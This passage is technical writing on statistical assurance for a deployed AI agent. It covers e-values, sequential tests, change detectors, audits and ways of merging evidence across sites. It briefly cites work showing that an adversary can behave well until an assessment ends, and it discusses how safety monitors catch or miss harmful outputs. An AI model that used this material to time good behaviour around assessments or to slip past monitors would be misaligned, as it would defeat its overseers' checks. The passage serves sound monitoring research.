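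Lindon and Kallus construct their sequence from a continuous mixture of bets above and below each candidate rate, so one formula gives both an upper and a lower bound. Howard and colleagues had used the same kind of mixture earlier. With the mixture's simplest setting, the upper bound for the agent's month is 1.12 in 100,000, which is weaker than the one-sided formula's bound because the mixture also provides a lower bound. It seems better to use the one-sided formula to support a claim and the alarm test to detect high rates.

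Using a single sequence for convenience can also reduce power. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a treatment that improved the response rate by 3 percentage points when only an improvement of 10 points would have mattered. A test designed to detect that the benefit was too small did so in 53.5% of trials, while the confidence sequence did so in 14.2%. The difference is partly due to their settings, because they allowed the dedicated test a 10% chance of error but used a 95% confidence sequence, which allows only 5%.

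### Older sequential tests and Bayes factors

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test has let statisticians check data repeatedly since the 1940s. It tracks the same ratio as the operator's capital, and it rejects the hypothesis at one threshold and accepts it at another. Brannath and Fischer point out that the e-value test for two simple hypotheses is Wald's test without the threshold for acceptance.

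For a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim and a 20% chance of wrongly giving up on a good agent, Wald's standard thresholds are 16 and 0.21. With a bet of 0.1, the operator could then announce success after 308,000 clean tasks, one day sooner, but one failure in the first 83,000 tasks would end the test. Ending the test makes sense for a factory that has to accept or reject a batch of goods, but the agent will go on producing data whether or not the test continues.

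Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, divide the permitted error among planned looks at the data. Sokolova and Sokolov compared the methods on the treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, with 20 looks and a 2.5% limit on false positives. An ordinary test repeated at every look gave 15% false positives. Of the methods that kept to the limit, the group-sequential design detected the benefit in 86% of trials, e-values in 72%, and a Bayesian rule with an adjusted threshold in 69%. Across 18 designs, the group-sequential method's advantage over e-values ranged from 2 to 29 percentage points and was greatest for small effects.

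They also report that e-values have more power under continuous monitoring, at 75% compared with 10% for the group-sequential test. That result is hard to accept, because their group-sequential boundary produced 4.3% false positives, well above its supposed limit of 2.5%. A boundary with too many false positives and almost no power is badly designed, so the comparison is weak evidence about which test is best for continuous use.

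Part of the gap at 20 looks comes from unused error. The e-value test produced false positives in only 1.2% of trials, about half the permitted rate. Brannath and Fischer prove that e-value tests and the flexible designs used in clinical trials are formally equivalent, meaning that each can be rewritten as the other. The main difference is that the clinical designs are meant to use all of the permitted error by the end of the trial, while e-value tests usually leave some so that testing can continue. For the example agent, little of the error goes unused in the long run, because its capital rises in such small steps that it reaches 20 almost exactly. If monitoring never ends and the agent's failure rate is exactly at its limit, the capital has very nearly a 5% chance of reaching 20.

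The better method therefore depends on whether testing has a natural end. A developer who must decide on a release in three months, and can plan when to analyze the data, should use a group-sequential or fixed test. E-values seem worth their lower power for a system that will stay in service for years, with checks prompted by incidents and customers' questions. Van Meer and Koning found something similar when they gave more credit for earlier detection. For a fairly patient user, their continuous test did better than a single test at any fixed date if it was given the right effect size in advance. The version that had to learn the effect size did worse than many of the fixed tests.

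Bayes factors resemble e-values even more closely. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis covers many failure rates, the probability is averaged over a prior on those rates. When the hypothesis under test specifies a single rate, every Bayes factor against it is an e-value. But the hypothesis that the rate is at or above the limit covers many rates, and Polson and colleagues note that the e-value guarantee then holds only on average over the prior.

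The difference can be large. Suppose an analyst compares a failure rate of a tenth of the limit with rates spread evenly between one and ten times the limit. The Bayes factor reaches 20 after only 95,000 clean tasks, because agents with most of those higher rates would have failed by then. An agent at the limit has a 39% chance of completing that many tasks without a failure. The Bayes factor is correct for someone who holds those beliefs about unsafe agents, but it doesn't keep the error rate to 5% for an agent at the limit. If the analyst puts all the prior weight for unsafe agents on the limit itself, the Bayes factor equals the operator's e-value again, and the required number of clean tasks returns to 333,000.

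## What the test shows when the failure rate changes over time

If the agent's e-value reaches 20, the operator can reject the hypothesis that the failure rate was at or above the limit on every task. If the rate is constant, the operator can conclude that it is below the limit. But the rate can change with each update, with the work customers send and with the attacks the agent faces. The rejection then shows only that the rate was below the limit at some point, perhaps for a single night. The same calculation also supports a stronger conclusion about the running-average rate.

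### A bound on the average so far

Write p₁, p₂, … for the true failure probabilities of successive tasks. Each may depend on everything that happened before that task, including earlier failures. As before, b is the bet as a fraction of the limit, and k is the number of failures in n tasks. A failure multiplies bᵏ by b and a clean task leaves it alone, so the expected multiplier for task i is

(1 − pᵢ) + b·pᵢ = 1 − (1 − b)·pᵢ ≤ e^(−(1 − b)·pᵢ)

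Multiplying by e^((1 − b)·pᵢ) makes up for this expected fall, so the quantity

M = bᵏ · e^((1 − b)·(p₁ + … + pₙ))

starts at 1 and never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The operator cannot calculate M, because it contains the unknown probabilities, but Ville's inequality still applies. The chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, and whenever M is below 1/α,

(p₁ + … + pₙ)/n < (ln(1/α) + k · ln(1/b)) / ((1 − b) · n)

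The left side is the running-average rate. With α at 5%, the right side is the same upper bound as for a constant rate, so the operator's figures stay the same but now describe the average rate. When the e-value reaches 20, the operator can conclude that the average rate up to that moment is below the limit.

The operator can no longer keep the lowest bound reached so far, because the average may have risen since. The bet b also has to stay fixed, because if the operator lowers it halfway through, the formula bounds a weighted average in which the later tasks count for more. The operator can still split the capital between several fixed bets, because the result depends only on the number of failures and the sum of the probabilities. Lindon and Kallus use the same fact in continuous time. In one of their simulations, the event rate swings by a factor of about 400, and their bounds contain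 the true cumulative rate throughout. They assume that the rate does not react to earlier events, but the argument above also holds when it does.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) also bounds the running average, without requiring independence or a common mean. Other published formulas are less general. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) assumes a single unchanging mean, a restriction that *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) criticises. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) allows the mean to change but relies on a large-sample approximation, which seems a poor fit for an agent with three failures a month.

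Howard and colleagues also point out that bounds built on a single bet never converge to the true value. With b = 0.1, the bound for an agent with a steady failure rate settles at 2.56 times that rate. Mixing many bets removes this gap.

### How a good record hides a bad update

Suppose the agent completes 1,000,000 tasks with a failure rate of practically zero, and then an update raises the rate to five times the limit. The running average stays below the limit for another 250,000 tasks, or about a week, during which the agent has 12 serious failures on average. The operator gets some warning before then, because with b = 0.1 the upper bound rises above the limit at about the third failure, which comes after two days on average. From then on, the record no longer supports the claim, but it does not yet refute it.

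An alarm test that has been running since the first day reacts much more slowly than one started on the day of the update. With a bet on three times the limit, its capital has fallen to two billionths by the time of the update, and it needs about 660,000 more tasks and 33 failures to reach 20. That takes 20 days, while the newer test would take about three. A long good record also delays a rule by Podkopaev and Ramdas, described in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which raises an alarm when the lower bound on a model's running error rate exceeds the upper bound on its earlier error rate by more than a set tolerance.

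The bound on the whole record also constrains the failure rate on recent tasks. After 1,000,000 clean tasks, the sum of all the failure probabilities is at most 3.33. In the worst case, the latest tasks account for the whole sum. The last 333,000 tasks therefore had an average rate no higher than the limit, but the last day's 33,000 could have averaged ten times the limit. Each failure in the record, however old, raises the bound on the sum by 2.56, so the bound soon becomes useless for an agent that fails occasionally.

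A window that starts on a date fixed in advance leaves out the old failures, but each new window adds a chance of error. If the operator runs a new 5% test every month, the chance of at least one false conclusion in a year can be as high as 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the operator can run each monthly test at 0.42%. The agent then needs 609,000 clean tasks in a month instead of 333,000.

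Restarting the test at each update has a similar drawback. The operator could reserve half of the 5% for the original version, a quarter for the first update, an eighth for the second, and so on. The original version then needs 410,000 clean tasks, and each update raises the requirement by 77,000. The tenth update needs about 1.2 million, which would take the agent more than a month to complete, while its developer may update it every week.

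Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old tasks. If a task's weight halves every month, the total weight never exceeds that of 1.44 million current tasks, so even a record with no failures cannot support a limit below about 1 in 480,000 on the discounted average failure rate. The supermartingale argument also no longer justifies repeated looks at the data, because each new task changes the weights of all the earlier ones.

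For known updates, restarting the test seems better than using a window of recent data or discounting older data, because a calendar window can mix data from two versions of the agent. Unannounced changes require an alarm designed to detect a change at an unknown date.

### Users, attackers and selective audits

Users may change what they send based on how the agent performs. If it handles invoices well, customers may start to send it harder ones, and an attacker who finds a trick that works will repeat it. The running-average bound allows for this because each failure probability can depend on the past. However, the bound applies only to the tasks people sent, not to those they might send after learning more.

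Operators also choose which outputs to check. Suppose that reviewers audit every payment task and a random 1% of the rest. As in the earlier example, payments make up 1% of the tasks, 1 payment task in 2,000 fails and no other task does. In a month, the reviewers check about 19,900 tasks and find five failures, or about 1 in 4,000, while the true rate is 1 in 200,000. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that the average of audited labels is generally biased under such selective auditing.

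The remedy is to divide each audited failure by the probability of auditing that task. A payment failure then counts once, and a failure found among the other tasks counts 100 times. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, build this weighting into an e-process. After each task, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ · (p₀ − L·X/q)

where λ is the stake, p₀ is the limit, q is the audit probability, L is 1 if the reviewers audit the task and 0 otherwise, and X is 1 if the task fails. The operator sets q before seeing the outcome and lets chance decide whether the audit takes place. The expected value of L·X/q is then the task's failure probability, so the bet is still fair at the limit.

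The capital must never become negative, so λ can be no larger than about the lowest audit probability. If reviewers check a random 10% of all tasks and find no failures, the e-value reaches 20 after 3 million tasks and 300,000 audits, the same number of checked tasks as the rule of three requires. If they instead check every payment and 1% of the other tasks, reaching 20 takes 30 million tasks, or two and a half years, and about 600,000 audits. The low audit rate for ordinary tasks slows the test because failures among them could go unnoticed. If an operator picks tasks by hand and records no probabilities, nobody can apply the correction.

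Targeting can still save work when failures are common. Gao and colleagues use language models to score every item and send human reviewers mostly the items whose labels are hard to predict, but every item has a minimum chance of being audited. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, versus 1,100 for the best alternative. They assume that the items are independent draws from an unchanging population. That width is 10,000 times the agent's limit, so the saving may not carry over to rare failures.

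Corrections for imperfect labels can fail. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), the guarantee may depend on an inequality that holds only with high probability. The total error then includes both the test's error and the chance that the inequality fails, so allowing 5% for each would give a total of 10%.

### Audits that search for failures

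Auditors often want to find weak spots rather than estimate an average. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results. They test two hypotheses side by side. The first is that the system reaches a required score on every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments). Rejecting it means the system has a weak spot. The second is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a set budget of cases. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

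The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated system that was bad at chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. The best method learned where the system was weak and also spread its capital over many possible starting points, so that a long search did not use up the evidence in advance. It found the weakness more often than audits with a sampling plan fixed beforehand, which often passed systems that had a weak spot. An auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 questions.

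Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the worst categories without being told which they were.

These audits can find large weaknesses quickly, but they cannot replace the agent's failure-rate test. A required accuracy of 85% allows 15,000 times as many failures as the agent's limit, and results on deliberately difficult cases reveal little about average performance. A pass shows that the system has no weak group only if the auditor would eventually have found one.

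### Failures that come to light late

A customer may take a month to notice that the agent paid the wrong account. If every failure takes 30 days to appear and the operator counts each task as a success until someone complains, the e-value reaches 20 on day ten no matter how bad the agent is.

The simplest fix is to leave out tasks less than 30 days old, which makes the bound valid but a month out of date. Counting tasks as their results arrive is risky, because customers may confirm good results within minutes and find bad ones much later. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments, where a treatment can change which outcomes arrive first. Its confidence sequences are indexed by calendar time instead of the order of the units.

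Delayed labels do less harm to random audits. According to *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), bounds from sampled labels stay valid if the choice of samples does not depend on labels that have yet to arrive. The bounds are wider until those labels arrive, because there are fewer labels to use.

### Many copies failing from one cause

The running-average theorem still holds when failures come in batches, but its conclusion can be much less useful. In the earlier example, a tool breaks about once in 5 million tasks and causes 50 failures each time. The long-run failure rate is exactly at the limit, but the rate between breaks is only about a fiftieth of that. After 333,000 clean tasks, the operator can therefore correctly announce that the running average is below the limit.

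When copies work simultaneously, there is no earlier failure to learn from. Suppose 1,000 copies of the agent each start a task at the same moment, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that a shared fault makes them all fail. Each task's failure probability is then exactly at the limit. After 333 such rounds, there is a 99.7% chance that all 333,000 tasks finished without failure, so a test that should pass such an agent at most 5% of the time passes it almost always.

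The operator should therefore treat each round as one observation and record the fraction of its tasks that failed. The bound still holds if n is the number of rounds and k is the sum of these fractions, but the agent now needs 333,000 clean rounds, or 333 million tasks. For the single agent with 1,000,000 tasks a month, the time required depends on how long a shared fault can last. If a fault can affect every task within a minute, the operator should group the tasks by minute and needs 231 clean days. If the operator has to group them by hour, that becomes 38 years.

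These figures assume the worst about dependence within a group. An operator can support the claim more easily by reliably limiting how many failures one incident can cause. If the agent always shuts down before one fault can cause more than 50 failures, the operator only needs to show that such incidents occur less than once in 5 million tasks, which takes about 17 months without an incident. A Bayesian analyst could instead put a prior on the strength of the dependence.

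Counting each failure in a batch separately can also cause false alarms. Suppose failures come in batches of 50 and the long-run rate is exactly at the limit. The alarm test that bets on three times the limit then has about a 54% chance of eventually going off, instead of at most 5%, because a single batch multiplies its capital by 3 fifty times.

Lenders have the same problem when a recession affects many borrowers at once. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) treats all the outcomes in a month as one block, because they are independent only after accounting for that month's common shock. Using different AI models instead of copies of one may not help much because, as Gao and colleagues note, different language models often make highly correlated errors.

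Operators should check for dependence in their own data before relying on a guarantee. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed recorded forecast streams through a family of sequential change detectors, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends publishing dependence diagnostics and the number of alarms on clean data alongside any anytime-valid claim.

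### Why the future needs a further assumption

If two agents have behaved identically so far, any test of their records gives both the same result, even if tomorrow one will continue unchanged and the other will start to fail on every second task. A bound on tomorrow's failure rate that holds for the second agent must be at least one half, and the same bound is useless for the first.

Zhou and colleagues use this argument to prove that nobody can usefully declare an audit passed before the auditor's budget runs out. Until then, an auditor who has found nothing may still find a failure, and a valid test is no more likely to declare a pass correctly than to declare one wrongly. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an adversary can exploit the same gap by behaving well until the assessment is over.

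The operator has to assume a limit on how much the failure rate can rise before claiming anything about next month. After 1,000,000 clean tasks, the running-average bound with b = 0.1 is 1 in 300,000. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 then also holds for next month if the average rate stays below three times its past level. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the test, such as a freeze on updates or a stable mix of customers. If the rate could rise tenfold, the same clean month supports a limit of only 1 in 30,000 for the next one.

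## Detecting that the system or its environment has changed

An operator who assumes that next month will resemble this one needs to find out quickly if it does not. As shown earlier, an alarm test that has run through a long clean period reacts slowly, and a bolder bet makes the delay longer. Suppose the test bets that the failure rate is five times the limit p₀, instead of three times. Each failure multiplies the capital by 5, and each clean task reduces it by about four parts in 100,000. If an update really does raise the rate to five times the limit, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

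5p₀ · ln 5 − 4p₀ ≈ 0.0000405 per task

A test that starts at the moment of the update has to gain ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 74,000 tasks, or just over two days. A test that has already run through 1,000,000 clean tasks has lost 40 by the time of the update, so it has to gain 43. This takes about 1.06 million tasks, during which the agent has about 53 serious failures. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this result, in which the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the good record.

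### Starting a new test at every task

Nobody knows in advance when a change will come, but the operator can start a new test at every task. Imagine that a new gambler arrives before each task with a stake of 1 and bets on five times the limit from then on. The CUSUM statistic, which dates from 1954, is the capital of the richest gambler. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is the capital of all the gamblers together. The operator doesn't need a separate account for each one. If L is the multiplier for the latest task (5 after a failure, slightly less than 1 after a clean task), the updates are

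CUSUM: new M = L · max(old M, 1)

Shiryaev-Roberts: new M = L · (old M + 1)

During a long clean period, CUSUM stays at about 1 because the newest gambler has lost almost nothing, and the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic settles at about 25,000. Neither falls further, however long the clean period lasts.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises both statistics. An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations up to then, provided nothing has changed. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is an e-detector because the gamblers have put in one unit per task, and fair bets cannot return more than that on average. If the operator raises the alarm when the statistic reaches A, the gamblers must have put in at least A units on average by then, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least A tasks.

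This guarantee is weaker than that of the earlier alarm test, which had at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. An e-detector will normally raise a false alarm eventually, and the operator controls only how often. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) bounds the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations at m/A. To average at least a year between false alarms, the agent's operator sets A to 12 million tasks, which limits the chance of a false alarm in the first month to at most 8%. An agent well inside its limit would cause fewer false alarms.

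The operator can also keep the 5% lifetime limit by giving later gamblers smaller stakes, so that the stakes never total more than 1. Detection then takes longer the later the change comes. If one gambler arrives each day and the stake on day s is 1/(s(s + 1)), a fivefold breach of the limit takes about 7 days to detect after one month of clean operation, 11 days after a year and 14 days after ten years.

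| Detector, betting on five times the limit | Limit on false alarms | Threshold | Approximate delay after 1,000,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test since the first day | 5% ever | 20 | 32 days |
| New test every day, with shrinking stakes | 5% ever | 20 | 7 days |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | One a year on average | 12 million | 4 days |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | One in 20 years on average | 240 million | 6 days |
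| CUSUM, threshold calculated for this agent | One a year on average | 170 | 3.5 days |

CUSUM would also be valid with a threshold of 12 million, but it would then need twelve days to detect the change, because it tracks only the richest gambler's money, which is much less than the gamblers' combined total. The agent's operator can calculate the lower threshold of 170 because an agent exactly at its limit is the worst case that the claim allows. When the behaviour before the change is too varied to calculate a threshold this way, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts.

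The operator can weigh false alarms against delays in detection. Reducing false alarms from one a year to one in 20 years delays detection by about 74,000 more tasks, during which an agent failing at five times its limit has about four more serious failures. Accepting one false alarm a year to avoid those failures seems reasonable.

These figures assume that the detector bets on the right failure rate. If the rate rises only to twice the limit, the detector's value falls on average from one failure to the next, and detection may take very long. Even a detector that bets on twice the limit would need about a month to detect that change. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator can split the bet across several possible rates.

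### A precedent in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem when they began to check the safety of new vaccines every week. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, for this purpose, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink in the United States has long used it. If past experience predicts μ adverse events by now and doctors have reported k, which is more than μ, the statistic is

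(k/μ)ᵏ · e^(μ − k)

This is the capital of a gambler who chose the best bet in hindsight. As shown earlier, choosing a bet this way breaks the 5% guarantee at a threshold of 20. Kulldorff's method restores the guarantee by raising the threshold and fixing in advance when surveillance will end. If surveillance ends once the expected number of events reaches ten, the number expected in the agent's first month at its limit, the threshold is about 32.

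The test works well for detecting whether a new vaccine has been riskier than an old one since the first dose. It is less suited to a product that becomes dangerous later, because it counts every event since the start, so a long good record delays detection. It also needs a reliable expected count of events. Researchers have one for a vaccine if they know how common the adverse event was before, but a new kind of AI agent has no such history, so its operator has to use the claimed limit instead.

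### Changes in inputs

Failures are the most direct sign of a dangerous change, but they are rare. The operator could instead monitor the tasks that customers send, which provide 33,000 observations a day. However, inputs and harm can each change without the other changing.

Suppose that customers start to send twice as many calendar requests and far fewer document searches, while payments stay at 1% of tasks. If serious failures happen only in payments, the failure rate remains 1 in 200,000 even though the inputs have shifted a lot. Suppose instead that a bank changes its payment system, and the agent begins to fail on 1 payment in 500 rather than 1 in 2,000. Customers' requests have not changed, but the failure rate is now 1 in 50,000, twice the limit of 1 in 100,000.

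A common tool for detecting a change in inputs is the conformal test martingale. It works as follows:

1. A score measures how normal each new item looks, for example how closely a task resembles earlier tasks.
2. The monitor ranks the new score among the scores so far and converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1.
3. If the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets that they are not, for instance that low numbers are too common.
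4. A capital of 20 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the items are not exchangeable.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested these martingales on a simulated classifier under several kinds of change. The martingales responded similarly to slow drift whether it was harmful or harmless. They did not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first item, because there were no earlier normal data for comparison. When 100 normal items came first, only a small fraction of 50 runs led to detection of a shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The evidence can also fade as shifted data accumulate and become the norm.

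*WATCH* (2025) uses weighted conformal martingales. The weights can compensate for an expected change in the mix of inputs, such as a growing share of payments, so that an alarm is more likely to indicate some other change. A change in inputs alone doesn't refute a claim about failures. If one triggers an alarm for the example agent, the best response is probably to audit more tasks of the kind that has become common.

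### Changes in calibration

A system that attaches probabilities to its outputs is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely are correct. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which looks for changes in calibration. It records where each actual result falls within the predicted distribution, ranks that position among the earlier ones, and bets that the ranks will stop being evenly spread. It uses the same shrinking stakes as the daily tests above, but starts a new bet at every observation.

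Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the remaining 96.2%. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change across all inputs, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the inputs and spread. ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent data with earlier data, did better in every scenario, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and average delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. ADWIN's false-alarm rate has no guarantee on longer streams, but on this evidence PITMonitor's guarantee comes with much slower detection. With their default settings, four of the other six detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams.

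Farran also acknowledges that PITMonitor may react too slowly after a long stable period, and it can miss a change if the ranks even out again before it has gathered enough evidence. The agent's clean month is 400 times longer than the stable period in these tests. PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, so a payment agent that was overconfident last month and is accurate today would trigger one.

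### Changes in harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose ignoring the inputs and using the rule mentioned earlier, which raises an alarm only if the error rate exceeds the rate in labelled data collected before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance. The rule keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a stated level.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. An alarm would sound only if the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. The only distortion that consistently triggered it was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, although this arguably looks the mildest to a human. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the heaviest fog consistently made it leave out the right label too often.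 A monitor that tracked the inputs could have reacted to all of these changes.

This rule takes longer to detect a change after a long good record. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the error rate exceeded its limit at any step, with bets that depend on recent results. They usually bet nothing while the average error rate is below the limit, so a good record doesn't use up the capital. But betting can't begin until the average rises above the limit. In the earlier example of a bad update after 1,000,000 tasks, that alone took about 250,000 more tasks.

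A test can detect a change sooner if it uses only recent data. Timans and colleagues monitored a system for recognising unfamiliar images as the share of such images rose in stages. Their test detected a breach of the 10% error limit after 563 steps on average when it used the whole record, and after 349 when it used only the last 50 steps. It gave no false alarms in either case. A plain average of the last 50 results reacted after 77 steps, but it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate for 71% of the settings they tried. On data from a ship's gas turbine, using only the last 200 steps cut the test's delay from 1,416 steps to 419.

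Choosing the bet from recent results keeps the guarantee, but dropping old losses from the capital breaks it. An alarm shows only that the rate was too high at some point, and it may no longer be too high.

All of these experiments involve frequent errors. At a limit of 10%, a hundred images produce about ten errors, while the agent running at its limit takes a month to have ten serious failures. No choice of bet can make up for the slower rate of failures, so the operator has to accept several failures before the alarm or find an earlier warning sign.

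### Stopping a single bad output

An operator can also try to catch each failure before it does damage. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor a language model's output as the model produces it. A second model scores the output at each step, and the monitor stops generation as soon as the score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold from labelled examples so that the monitor stops no more than a set share of good outputs. They compare this rule with two versions of a more complex sequential test that uses the same scores.

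The simple threshold was competitive with the sequential tests. On solutions to mathematics problems, it flagged wrong answers about halfway through, much earlier than they did. The sequential tests caught more failures than the threshold in some settings and fewer in others, and one of them exceeded its false-alarm limit at two strict settings. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs with a scoring model trained on the same kind of data, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose safety model on another data set.

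This is a different task from monitoring a failure rate, so the result doesn't show that sequential tests are unnecessary. The threshold's guarantee holds only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the outputs in use. After a change, the threshold may be wrong, and the monitor can't detect that. If the monitor stops 5% of good outputs, the example agent also loses about 50,000 tasks a month to false alarms.

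### When the monitor always raises an alarm

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* gives the strongest warning against relying on a guarantee. Its experiments run three forecasting models on five real datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A small filter corrects each model's forecasts as results arrive, and a conformal test martingale monitors the filter's errors. Each alarm makes the filter adapt more strongly.

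If the errors had been exchangeable, about 7 of the 135 runs would have had an alarm at the 5% level. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. The runs are not independent, since they reuse the same five data sets, and some of the data may have drifted. But an operator learns nothing from a monitor that always goes off, even if something has changed.

In control experiments on artificial scores that were exchangeable, the same martingale raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the program was working. When artificial data with no drift passed through the complete system, including the filter, all 60 runs had alarms. The filter changes as it learns, which changes the errors that the martingale receives. Successive observations also overlap, because each covers the next 96 time steps and shares 95 of them with the one before. Replacing the martingale with CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts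 didn't help, because they used the same data.

The automatic response did the most damage. On the weather data, errors rose for a while, and the martingale raised an alarm every five to ten steps. The repeated alarms kept the filter in its most reactive state, and at the worst moment one model's squared error was 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew so large in all six runs that the experiment had to stop. Further tests showed that this failure came from the part of the response that reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. Even on artificial data with real changes, the system adapted more slowly with the monitor than without it, and its final error was about four times as large. The useful part of the design was a rule that limited the effect of extreme observations, and that rule needs no statistical guarantee.

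The agent's failure-rate alarm is less vulnerable to this problem. It requires only that each task's failure probability, given everything that happened before, stays within the limit. The tasks need not be exchangeable, so weekly changes in workload don't invalidate the alarm. But failures that share a cause can break this condition, so the operator should still replay old records and simulated data through the alarm before connecting it to any automatic action.

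A sensible first response to an alarm does little harm if the alarm is false. For example, the agent could hold all payments for a person to approve, which would delay customers by a few hours. If it instead retrained itself after every alarm, each false alarm would create a new version, and the old operating record might not apply to it.

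## Combining evidence from different sites, versions and sources

The example agent has so far had a single operating record, but its developer may have separate records for each customer's site and each version, and others from simulations and expert reviews. E-values are easy to combine, but the claim the result supports depends on what each e-value tested and how the developer combined them.

Suppose three sites each run a copy of the agent, and each tests the hypothesis that its own failure rate is at or above the limit of 1 in 100,000. Site A has an e-value of 30, site B has 2 and site C has 0.5.

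### When to multiply and when to average

If two e-values X and Y are independent, their product is also an e-value, because

E[X · Y] = E[X] · E[Y] ≤ 1

The e-values need not be fully independent. Site B may open after site A and choose its bet after seeing site A's results. The product is still an e-value if the expected value of Y is at most 1 whatever X turned out to be. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, call such e-values sequential. They imagine a series of laboratories, each of which ensures that its result is valid given the earlier ones.

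This rule suits a meta-analysis that grows as new studies arrive. Researchers often run a second trial because the first looked promising, but a conventional meta-analysis assumes that the number of studies does not depend on their results. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, mention ter Schure and Grünwald's work on meta-analysis as a use of the product. The agent's developer can likewise open a fourth site because the first three did well, as long as sites that do badly stay in the product.

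If nobody knows how the e-values depend on one another, the developer should average them. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so

E[(X + Y)/2] = (E[X] + E[Y])/2 ≤ 1

Multiplying e-values computed from the same data can badly overstate the evidence. Suppose two analysts apply the same test to the same log, and under the null hypothesis the e-value is 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise. The product of their two results is 400 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 20, but a valid e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

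For the three sites, the product is 30 and the average is 10.8. If one outage of a shared payment service can cause failures at all three sites in the same minute, the developer should use the average, which falls short of 20.

Vovk and Wang proved that, without knowledge of the dependence, no rule that treats the sites alike can do better than averaging. Following their proof, suppose a rule merged e-values of 30, 2 and 0.5, whose average is about 10.8, into 15. Suppose also that the sites receive these three numbers in random order with probability 1/10.8, and that otherwise all three receive 0. Each site's expected value is then 1, so these are valid e-values. But the merged result has an expected value of at least 15/10.8, or about 1.4, so it is not an e-value.

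Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging e-values*, extended this to rules that treat the sites differently, and found that only weighted averages are worth using. Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, writes the result as

F(e₁, …, e_K) ≤ 1 + Σ wₖ · (eₖ − 1)

for any valid merging rule F, where the weights wₖ are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. In betting terms, the developer divides a stake of 1 among the sites and keeps the rest. The weights have to be fixed before the results are known.

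Sequential e-values allow more rules. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, prove that for every valid rule there is a betting rule that does at least as well. When a new e-value e arrives, the betting rule multiplies the capital by 1 + s·(e − 1), where s is the share of capital staked, between 0 and 1 and chosen from earlier results. Using s = 1 every time gives the product of the e-values, which is 30 for the three sites. Using s = 1/2 gives 17.4, but a site with an e-value of 0 would then halve the capital instead of reducing it to 0.

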